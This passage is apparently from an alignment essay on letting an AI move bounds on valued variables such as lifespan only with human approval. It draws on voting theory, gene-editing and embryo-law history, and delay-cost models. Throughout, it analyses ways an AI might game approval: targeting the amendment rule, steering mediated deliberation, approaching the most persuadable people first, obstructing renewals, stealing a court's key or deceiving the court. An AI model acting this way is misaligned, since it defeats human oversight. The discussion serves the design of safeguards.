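Suppose moving a bound requires 60% support, but a simple majority can amend that requirement. If a proposal fails with 55% support, its supporters can vote to lower the threshold to 50% and then pass the proposal on a second vote, so a simple majority is enough to move the bound.

Changing the approval rule must therefore be at least as hard as making any change the rule controls. An amended rule should apply only to later proposals, so that nobody can rewrite it to rescue one that has just failed. The AI should have no power to propose amendments, since it would otherwise find it easier to target the rule than the bound.

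A rule that is very hard to change favors whoever wrote it. In a society without ageing, the people who wrote it might still be voting to keep it two centuries later.

### Gene editing and the consensus nobody could declare

Two decisions about inherited human biology show how much depends on specifying who must approve. *Germline* editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted an international summit on it in Washington.

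On 3 December the organizing committee published its conclusions as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It wrote that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes the committee's view that no proposed use yet met its criteria and that the matter should be revisited regularly as science and social attitudes changed.

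The committee did not say which society had to agree, how much agreement was needed, or who would declare that consensus had been reached. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, pointed out in its response, *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, that the summit wasn't designed to produce consensus even among its own participants.

The condition weakened quickly. In February 2017 a report from the US National Academies accepted that clinical trials might go ahead under strict conditions, with continuing public participation in place of consensus. In November 2018, days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 condition but called for a pathway toward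 trials and for attention to societal effects, not consensus. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

In 2020 an international commission recommended extensive public dialogue before any country decided whether to permit heritable editing, which moved the decision from society at large to national governments. A third summit, in London in March 2023, still judged heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 several professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Nobody appears to have declared that the consensus called for in 2015 has been reached, and it is unclear who could.

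### Mitochondrial donation and a chain of approvers

Britain handled a related question very differently. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and mothers can pass on faulty copies that cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors transfer the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child inherits a little of the donor's DNA, and a daughter may pass it on to her own children.

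British law prohibited implanting embryos with altered DNA. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, provided both houses agreed. The law thus specified in advance who could relax the ban and for what purpose.

The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, convened scientific reviews in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and ran a public consultation in 2012. On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. The House of Lords approved them on 24 February by 280 to 48. After another scientific review, the regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, but the regulator still has to approve each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children to seven women.

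| | Germline editing after the 2015 summit | Mitochondrial donation in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | "Society", with no membership defined | Parliament for the rule, the regulator for each clinic and patient, and the patient herself |
| What counted as yes | A consensus that nobody had power to declare | Majority votes, then licences |
| Role of the public | To agree broadly, by no stated method | To elect members of Parliament and answer a consultation that didn't bind them |
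| Role of people abroad | Included in principle | None |
| Result | No recognized approval; one scientist went ahead anyway | Eight births reported ten years after the votes |

Britain's chain of approvers, which did not require the world's agreement, closely resembles what a grant for ageing would need. Parliament allowed one purpose and a specified set of techniques, the regulator could halt treatment at any patient, and no woman had to take part.

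But the case was easier than ageing, because a few dozen families using the treatment have almost no effect on anyone else's pension or children. Outsiders therefore had little reason to demand a vote, whereas approving lives of 150 years would give them a reason. Britain also couldn't decide for other countries. In 2016 an American doctor reported that a boy had been born after similar treatment in Mexico, while Congress was preventing the US regulator from considering applications for it.

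### The counting rule

When many people must approve a bound together, someone has to combine their opinions into one answer. *Social choice theory* is the study of ways to do this. Conitzer and colleagues, who want to apply it to AI, begin by assuming a "stakeholder population" of people the system will affect. Organizers could survey a representative sample of these people, let them elect representatives, or let each person delegate their say to someone they trust. The organizers still have to decide who the stakeholders are.

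So does the counting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three plans for ageing.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. All three rules are respectable, so an organizer who had seen the ballots could get any of the plans approved by choosing the rule that favors it.

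Splitting an option is another way to manipulate the result of a vote. Suppose 52% of voters want to keep the present bound and 48% want to raise it. If the ballot offers both "keep it" and "keep it and review it in ten years", and the 52% divide evenly, the higher bound wins with 48% of first choices. Voting rules that satisfy *independence of clones* prevent this, but the Borda count, which some standard ways of training AI on human feedback use implicitly, is not one of them.

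Voters can also exaggerate. Say three people prefer lifespan limits of 90, 120 and 120, which average 110. If the first claims to want 60, the average falls to 100, closer to the 90 she wants. The median stays at 120 whatever she claims, so she gains nothing by lying. The median gives this protection in a vote on a single number, but a grant contains several. For choices in general, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any reasonable voting rule.

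*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, describes conditions under which methods of learning from human feedback provably violate properties like these. Such proofs can rule out a bad way of counting approval, but they don't establish whose approval should count.

### Asking the public what an AI should do

Some developers have tried collecting public judgments about AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers trained one model on the resulting "constitution" and another on the principles of the developer, Anthropic. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias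 on all nine dimensions tested. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas.

To choose the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups and multiplied together the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% support in both groups. This is a good way to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. But the threshold had no democratic basis, because the researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. If there had been three groups, a statement with 85% support in each would have scored 0.61 and failed.

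"Collective Constitutional AI" is admirably open about the researchers' other choices. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals until 275 statements remained, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Setting a bound is mostly a matter of resolving such conflicts. For example, nearly everyone would agree that people should live longer and that there should be room for children, but these goals can conflict.

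The next year, OpenAI ran a wider exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Rankings by a model that applied OpenAI's written rules matched the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI consulted the participants but kept the power to approve changes. It chose the prompts, decided internally which changes to adopt, and didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

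### Machines that mediate and machines that represent

Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* looks for a statement that a group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people in Britain, usually in groups of five, privately wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted candidate statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system put forward the winners of this simulated election. Members ranked these statements, criticized the winner and received revised versions.

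The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were trained amateurs. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. They found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts. But a 12-point shift that crosses 50% would be enough to move a bound, so an AI that is trying to move the bound shouldn't be the mediator.

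The organizers vetted the questions and left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. They also chose how to combine the predicted rankings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* calls that step a "transparent lever", since a designer can weight everyone equally or explicitly amplify a minority. The rules tried in an earlier system included counting only the most dissatisfied member. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection by the critic Volpe, that a search for consensus may conflict with the freedom to argue, which deliberation is supposed to protect. A statement everyone can endorse may also be too vague for an AI to work out what it has approval to do.

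*Habermolt* (2026) points out that human attention limits participation, because people still have to read, write and come back. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea with 746 Americans, who used three methods to divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Participants rated joining the discussion themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent at 6.9, and being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy at 6.1. In the direct discussions, each person talked with four AI agents and no other humans.

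Before that, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if it spoke later, or if the client told it to write more, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least. People with equal votes could therefore have unequal influence because one had a better agent or knew how to instruct it. Four-fifths of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. The organizer again decides how many agents take part and whom they represent.

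Agents could still bargain over the terms of a grant, as long as they put the result to a human vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for collective control throughout an AI's development and deployment. Moving a bound years after training requires a new decision at that time, whatever the public said when the model was built.

### What people say about living longer

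The fullest survey of attitudes to much longer lives appears to be from 2013, when the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Would you want the treatment? | 38% yes, 56% no |
| Would most other people want it? | 68% yes |
| Would it be good or bad for society? | 41% good, 51% bad |
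| Should everyone who wants it be able to get it? | 79% yes |

The same people could approve or refuse a change depending on the question. They would keep the old bound if a government asked whether longer lives would be good for society, but would overwhelmingly approve moving it if asked whether people who want treatment should be able to have it. Most respondents wouldn't take the treatment themselves, so if the majority decided by what it wanted for itself, it might deny the treatment to a large minority who would take it.

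Approval also depends on how the treatment is described. In a separate American survey that Donner and colleagues published in 2016, most respondents wanted to live to 120 or more, and the share was larger when good health was guaranteed. Neither survey described how the change would affect births, pensions or population. All the respondents in both surveys were Americans, who make up about 4% of the people a worldwide bound would cover.

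## Deadlock and the cost of waiting

Americans in the Pew survey were divided over whether much longer lives would be good for society. If an AI may move a bound only with approval, a split like that leaves the old bound in force. The same happens when the two chambers of a parliament pass different versions of the plan, or when a government never holds a vote. Because supporters of a change have to win at every stage, opponents can stop it at any one of them, often by doing nothing.

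This advantage grows with the number of people who must agree. If each approver agrees independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all *n* agree is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for twenty approvers and 0.6% for a hundred. Real approvers read the same reports and tend to agree or refuse together, so unanimity is more likely than this, but its chance cannot exceed 95%.

Allowing proposals to pass despite a few dissents prevents deadlock over good proposals but also lets more dangerous ones through. Suppose each of twenty approvers has a 95% chance of approving a good proposal and an 80% chance of approving a dangerous one.

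| Approvals needed, out of 20 | Chance that a good proposal passes | Chance that a dangerous one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 1% |
| 18 | 92% | 21% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

With a threshold of 15, the twenty approvers stop dangerous proposals no more often than one approver would alone.

### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the choice of threshold as a trade-off between two costs. Let *k* be the number of people who must agree. *E*(*k*) is the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against her wishes. It falls as *k* rises and reaches zero under unanimity, because then nobody can do anything to her that she hasn't accepted. *D*(*k*) is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with *k*, and fastest near unanimity, because each approver then becomes indispensable and can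 hold out for better terms. The best threshold minimizes

*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

The threshold for approval should be high where people who are overruled could lose their lives or basic rights, and lower for routine matters. There is no special reason to set it at a simple majority.

For ageing, *D* has to include the people who die during the debate. Most would be patients with no part in the bargaining, so the bargainers may have little reason to hurry. A patient who dies because one approver in a hundred refused has also been overruled, so the first cost doesn't really reach zero under unanimity.

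The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), considers who must agree as well as how many. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Suppose the bound on life expectancy is 85 years, and three veto players prefer 90, 100 and 110. If each accepts any bound that is no further from its preference than 85 is, they will accept increases up to 95, 115 and 135 respectively, so the bound can rise to at most 95. Adding a fourth veto player that prefers 105 would not change this limit, but adding one that prefers 85 would block every increase.

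Shortening the list of approvers helps only if it removes the most reluctant one, who may have the best reasons for refusing. A long list can work well if the approvers want similar things, as Britain's approval of mitochondrial donation showed.

### Fourteen days

Embryo research has had a bound of this kind for decades, a time limit that only a vote can change. In 1984, a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Research must stop at 14 days or when the *primitive streak* appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form.

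Warnock defended the choice of 14 days on practical grounds. The committee needed a clear limit, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

For about 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, dates the techniques that changed this to 2016 onward. Laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. People can easily agree on a bound that nobody can reach. The present maximum lifespan is still that kind of bound, and agreement about it will probably get harder once a treatment to extend it exists.

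In 2024, Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, proposed letting researchers apply, one project at a time, to keep embryos for up to 28 days. Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports that an international group of experts has also published a roadmap to 28 days. Parliament would have to change the law, and changing only the number of days wouldn't be enough, because the rule also stops research when the primitive streak appears, at around two weeks. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the regulator's chief executive said an amendment would have to deal with both limits.

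None of this has changed the limit. In 2023 the regulator sent the government wider proposals for updating the Act, and PoliticsHome later reported that the government had not formally responded. The House of Lords debated the Act on 4 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people and planned to publish its final report in the autumn. In early December, the Council's *Public dialogue* page still listed whether to revisit the rule as an open question.

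Other legislatures have acted, though cautiously. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the new law keeps the 14-day maximum.

### Deadlock or caution

Supporters of a 28-day limit say that little is known about what happens to an embryo after day 14, and that research on this period could explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the change, argues that the 14-day limit also discourages projects that would come close to it, because permission and funding are harder to get.

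Opponents worry that one extension would lead to another. Science and Culture Today's *How Far Will Experiments on the Unborn Go?* (2026) claims that the 14-day rule was a "ruse that outlawed what could not yet be done" and that it was dropped as soon as scientists could reach it. But in Britain the limit has held for about ten years since scientists became able to reach it, and the same article describes experiments published in January 2026 that stopped at two weeks or earlier because of such rules. The worry about further extensions is still reasonable, because the case for 28 days rests on what scientists could learn, and they could presumably learn more by going past day 28 too.

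It is also unclear what the public wants. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reported that participants in a 2023 public dialogue with about 70 people mostly favored some extension. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, points to overwhelming opposition in the regulator's consultation. Anyone could answer the consultation, so it attracted people who already cared. Participants in the dialogue had time and information, but 70 people are a small sample, and the organizers chose the information.

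A delay looks like caution if somebody is using the time to learn something that could change the answer, and has to report by a known date. The Nuffield review meets both conditions. The government's silence doesn't look like caution, because although the government may be waiting for the review, nothing obliges it to answer once the review is finished. Its silence is closer to drift than to deadlock, because deadlock requires two sides that have each tried to win.

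Drift can delay even a reform that few people oppose. Britain still regulates vets under a 1966 act, and officials have been preparing a replacement. In Vet Times' *Veterinary Surgeon's Act* (2026), the civil servant in charge says the biggest threat is a crowded legislative programme, which could displace a reform that people see as "desirable but not urgent".

### What a year of delay costs

Nobody can count the lives lost to the 14-day limit, because nobody knows what the forbidden research would have found. The death toll of delay is easier to estimate for ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The number attributed to ageing depends on which diseases one includes, but a common round figure is 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year.

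Waiting *T* years is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *H* > *c* × *T*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of some harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the yearly cost of delay. If the harm is the death of all 8 billion people, a year's delay pays when it lowers the probability by more than 36.5 million divided by 8 billion, which is about 0.46 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to lower it by about 4.6 points. The 0.46% is also the average person's chance of dying of ageing in a given year, so for that person waiting makes sense as long as each year removes more risk than it adds.

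Each extra year of waiting is justified only if the fall in risk that year saves more lives, on average, than ageing takes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and falls by a fifth every year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points, the seventh by 0.52 and the eighth by 0.42. The eighth year's reduction is too small to justify the wait, so people should wait seven years and then go ahead with a remaining risk of about 2.1%. Ageing would have killed about 256 million people by then, but the lower risk would save about 632 million lives on average. Judged only by the total, waiting seventeen years would still be better than launching immediately, even though each of the last ten years would lose more lives than it saved on average.

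If the risk fell by only a fiftieth each year, the first year would lower it by 0.2 points and waiting would not be worthwhile. If it halved every year, a four-year wait would be enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, where very slow and very fast progress on safety both favor an early start and progress at a rate in between favors the longest waits.

The answer is different when the feared harm is smaller. Suppose the treatment would go to the billion oldest people, who account for most deaths from ageing, and the fear is that it will kill one in fifty of them, or 20 million people. More people would die of ageing during a year's delay than the delay would save, even if it removed the danger completely. A trial would be better than either a worldwide launch or a worldwide delay, as long as the danger shows up quickly.

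### What the calculation leaves out

The 0.46-point threshold for a year's delay counts postponed deaths as prevented ones. A treatment that lets people live to 150 would give a dying 75-year-old up to 75 more years, while a catastrophe would take about 115 years from the average person, who is now in their thirties. Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the threshold to about 0.3 points.

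This calculation also leaves out people who haven't been born. If the catastrophe also prevented 80 billion births over the coming centuries, and those lives counted equally, the threshold would be about 0.04 points. Many philosophers would go much further, and others would give these possible people no weight.

The calculation also counts a death the AI causes the same as one it fails to prevent. Doctors, courts and most people don't weigh the two equally. Someone who shares their view could demand a much larger benefit before exposing people to a new danger, though it is hard to say how much larger.

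A slow rollout doesn't reduce the harm of delay. If clinics need twenty years to reach everyone, starting a year late means finishing a year late, and the additional deaths eventually add up to a full year's worth. Building the clinics during the debate would prevent some of these deaths.

The rule's largest weakness is Δ*p*. Nobody can measure a half-point change in the probability of something that has never happened, and the AI that wants approval may be the only one offering an estimate. That AI would gain by reporting that a delay makes no difference. The rule is more useful for ruling out bad arguments. For example, a government that blocks the treatment for thirty years to avoid a catastrophe implicitly claims that waiting will lower the probability by almost 14 points.

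### The case for urgency

Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, which he expects would bring treatments for ageing with it. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the latter being the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

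(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and few people would accept the gamble. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he lets the risk fall over time and gives less weight to distant years, waiting is better in many of his cases. He usually recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system to test.

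Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Part of the disagreement is over the scope of Bostrom's paper, which considers only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom writes in an opening note that any overall judgment about timing would have to include other important factors.

His model also helps explain why approvers may never agree on a date. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, so she gains from waiting if a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that. For a man of 85, the chance is around 10%. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, she should want to wait and he should want to go ahead. More information won't settle their disagreement, because it would remain even if both fully understood the same evidence. *A simple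 model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, which is a reason to worry about giving elderly approvers a casting vote.

The order in which people approve changes also matters. Bostrom considers a case in which the rate of age-related decline is about to fall by 90% without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years for a safer launch would then expose people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. If people approved a treatment for ageing first, they would therefore face less risk of death while waiting to widen any other bound.

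### The reversal test and irreversible choices

Some people reject a longer life because they are used to the present one. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, the test asks whether they think lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present value is the best one. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect *status quo bias*, a preference for the existing state just because it exists.

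Hardly anyone wants average life expectancy to fall from 73 to 50. Someone who also opposes a rise to 150 therefore has to explain what is special about 73. That is difficult, because life expectancy was far lower two centuries ago and few people want to go back.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*. Suppose a pollutant would shorten everyone's life by thirty years, and doctors offset this with a drug that adds thirty. Later the pollutant disappears. If people would keep taking the drug, which now gives them thirty extra years, it's hard to see why they would refuse it today.

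Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to oppose a change. It may carry transition costs or unknown risks, or evolution may have settled on the current value for a reason. An approver can also pass both tests and still vote no this year. She may think 150 is better than 73 but want twenty years of trial results before anyone makes the change permanent. The tests are aimed at people who would never approve, so they offer little guidance on when to approve.

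Her argument rests on irreversibility. People who refuse a permanent injection today can approve it next year, but if they approve it today, they can't take it back. When waiting brings new information, keeping the choice open has value in itself. This is a strong argument for society as a whole but a weak one for the patients, because 36.5 million people a year will die before they can approve anything. Since delay also does permanent harm, the argument favors the old bound only to the extent that a bad treatment would do more, and that has to be shown for each proposal.

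### Ways out of a deadlock

Designers could make a bound expire unless people renew it. Harvard Gazette's *You’re getting a divorce. What happens to the frozen embryo?* (2026) describes a similar idea for American fertility clinics, which store more than a million embryos. Some clients lose contact or stop paying and never decide what should happen to theirs. The lawyer Julia Hesse wants a legal limit of ten years on storage, which would end it even without a decision from the client.

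If a bound expires unless approvers agree to renew it, an AI that scores better under a higher bound has a reason to obstruct agreement, because it gains whenever they fail to agree and no longer has to persuade anyone. Expiry also worsens the outcome when no agreement is reached, so people who want a modest bound may accept almost any proposal. And an expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider the bound. In 1996 the US Congress used a yearly spending bill to ban federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since, as Kheriaty recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*.

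A milder version seems better. When the date arrives, the approvers must vote, but the old bound stays if they refuse. This would end drift without giving anyone a reason to prevent an answer, though it wouldn't end a real deadlock.

**Individual opt-in.** If each person decides about the treatment for herself, nobody can block it in a collective vote. But the treatment would still affect people who never agreed to it. The AI could also approach people one at a time, starting with the easiest to influence, as the chatbots trained on user ratings learned to do. A cap would limit the effect on outsiders. With a cap of ten million patients, the world's population would barely change, and collective approval would be needed only to exceed that number. But somebody would have to choose the patients, and by the time the cap was reached, they would be determined supporters of the next increase.

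**Lower thresholds for reversible changes.** A yearly dose might need a simple majority and a permanent injection a much larger one, such as the 64% that can prevent voting in circles. This remedy has the strongest argument of those here because it follows directly from Buchanan and Tullock, since people lose less by being overruled if they can reverse the decision later. Its weak point is that it depends on classifying changes correctly. A yearly dose is reversible only if patients can stop safely, and the AI that designed the dose knows the most about that and gains if the dose is classified as reversible. A series of reversible steps can also add up to a large change as people get used to each one.

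An independent tie-breaking commission could decide whenever the usual approvers hadn't answered within, say, two years. But a side that expects the commission to agree with it has no reason to compromise, so the commission can make deadlock more common. It also leaves the decision to a few people, who are easier for an AI to study and influence than a nation, and it reopens the question of whose approval counts.

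Letting the AI decide is the quickest way to end a deadlock, but it defeats the purpose of the rule, since a constraint the AI can lift whenever people hesitate doesn't constrain it much. Making the AI indifferent to the result wouldn't help, because it would then have no reason to choose well. A limited role is easier to defend. The AI could be allowed to tighten a bound during a deadlock but never to widen one, or to choose among plans the approvers had already accepted. Even tightening needs limits, because a lower ceiling on population could be terrible for people who want children.

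### When nobody is left to approve

An approver can also disappear. In the late 1970s, US regulations required an Ethics Advisory Board to review federally funded research on embryos in the laboratory. The board endorsed such research in principle in 1979, but its charter expired before it had approved any project, and no government re-established it. Its approval was still required, so according to Kheriaty, who opposes this research, funding was blocked until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993.

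The bound had been frozen for about fourteen years, though nobody had decided to freeze it. It could change again only because Congress had authority over the board. An AI would need a similar rule of succession for replacing an approver that no longer exists, and for replacing its successor if that disappears too.

A list of successors doesn't help if no one on it is competent. Suppose people have relied on AI for biology and forecasting for a century, and nobody can pass even a simple test of understanding about a proposed change. Under a strict reading, no valid approval is possible, so the bounds stay where the last competent approvers left them. Bostrom lists a related danger among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, which is that a short moratorium could become permanent without anyone formally making it so.

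Frozen bounds can become intolerable when the world changes. Suppose a new disease spreads, and the AI could stop it only by tracing everyone's contacts, which would reduce privacy below the permitted minimum. People might desperately want the AI to act but be unable to give an approval it would accept as valid.

Lowering the standard of competence would let people widen the bounds, but their approval would protect nobody. The AI can't judge competence either, because it could keep dismissing approvers as unfit until it found some who agreed with it. It would be better to treat people's ability to understand and decide as a valued variable with its own floor, so that the AI may not let it decay. This has to begin while there are still people who can tell whether it is working.

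## Whether approval brings back the problem of specifying values

Designers who tell an AI to protect people's ability to understand and decide must also define understanding and deciding for it. Almost every other safeguard on approval requires similar definitions. Range preservation was attractive because it seemed to avoid the *value-specification problem*, the difficulty of describing human values completely and correctly enough for a machine to act on them. If the AI needs such a description to recognize a valid approval, designers still have to solve that problem.

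The objection applies even to a single grant. Suppose people vote to let any adult who asks take a treatment and live to 150. While carrying out the grant, the AI must still protect everything else people care about, so it needs a list of valued variables and a good measure of each. If it measures life by heartbeats, for example, it will count a patient in a permanent coma as a success.

The AI also has to determine who counts as human. After a century of repairs, some patients may have artificial tissue in place of half their brain cells, and the AI must decide whether they still count toward the population bound and whether they can still vote. It must also judge whether the approval was free and informed, which depends on the line between informing people and manipulating them.

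The hardest limits to specify are those the voters assumed but never stated. The grant did not require that the treatment leave patients able to grieve. The voters would have refused a treatment that took this ability away, but nobody thought to ask them.

Biology can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on what people care about. According to the objection, the difficulty has therefore only moved from the AI's goal to its reading of the approval. That isn't obviously safer. An AI that scores better with a wider bound will look for the easiest way to produce an event that fits its definition of approval. If the definition lists ten conditions for a valid vote and people care about eleven, the AI has a reason to sacrifice the eleventh, just as the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices any attribute its objective leaves out.

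### Judging the process instead of the outcome

A judge can decide whether an election was fair without knowing which candidate would govern best. Similarly, an AI might recognize an acceptable process of approval without being able to describe a good future. *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, connects this idea with what Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means specifying how to find out what is good instead of specifying it directly.

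Specifying what makes a vote fair could take far less work than specifying values. With thirty valued variables and only ten possible levels for each, there are 10³⁰ combinations to rank. A checklist for a fair vote might have a few dozen items, and most would be the same whether the vote was about lifespan or privacy.

But judges can go beyond a checklist, because election law uses broad phrases such as "undue influence". They can recognize a new trick as unfair even though no statute mentions it. People who cheat in elections also have limited time and imagination. An AI that searches through thousands of ways to win a vote will probably find some that break no written rule.

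Designers could leave that judgement to a human court and have the AI check only for the court's digital signature, which requires no knowledge of human values. But a signature proves only that somebody used the right key. An AI could steal the key or deceive the court, so the designers need another rule against interfering with the court, and "interfering" is about as hard to define as "manipulating". They are still better off, because they only have to protect one institution rather than describe a whole future.

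### When a cautious reading helps

Another reply is that the AI doesn't need to understand a grant perfectly, because reading it too narrowly is a much less serious mistake than reading it too widely. With too narrow a reading, people lose a benefit only until somebody clarifies the wording, whereas the AI may do harm that nobody can undo if it reads the grant too widely.

Let *p* be the probability that people meant to permit some action, *B* the benefit if they did and *H* the harm if they didn't. The AI should act without asking again only if

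*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 99%. An AI with a mediocre understanding of human values can follow this rule safely if it knows where its understanding is unreliable, because it then acts in the clear cases and asks about the rest.

Christiano's essay gives an example of what happens when the AI ignores the size of the harm. An agent called Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. His overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. To prevent this, Hugh needs to rate crossing a bridge that will collapse far lower than taking an unnecessary detour.

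The ratio of harm to benefit is itself a value judgement, but a rough estimate may be good enough. If the true ratio is 999 and the AI uses 99, it acts when it is 99% sure instead of 99.9% sure. That error matters, but it is much smaller than the error of pursuing the wrong future.

Reading an approval cautiously doesn't work when every reading puts some variable at risk. For example, if humans approve longer lives and the AI carries this out, it can't preserve both the number of births and the limit on population, so it has to know which matters more.

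Reading the approval narrowly also fails when inaction does harm. Suppose ten million patients depend on a yearly dose and the factory's main ingredient becomes contaminated. The only substitute is a compound that the approvers never reviewed. Stopping treatment could kill the patients, and so could the substitute, so the AI faces a choice between the two risks even if it reads the approval narrowly.

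Designers could write a fallback for each activity, such as keeping patients on the last formula the regulator accepted, but somebody has to foresee the need for each one. The cautious reading therefore works best for new and optional projects. It becomes less useful as people depend more on what earlier approvals allowed, so the AI will need to understand human values better as approvals accumulate.

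### Drawing a box around human values

Q Home's *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* proposes a way to protect human values without identifying them, which Q Home described in the comments as a way to "draw a box around human values". The post orders all variables by how easily a person could comprehend or change them. A chair comes before a fly because it is larger and slower. Diamonds come before the individual atoms inside them, and quantum entanglements between atoms come last. Q Home argues that people formed their values by dealing with variables near the start of this order, so their values must lie there. An AI that leaves those variables undisturbed doesn't have to know which of them people value.

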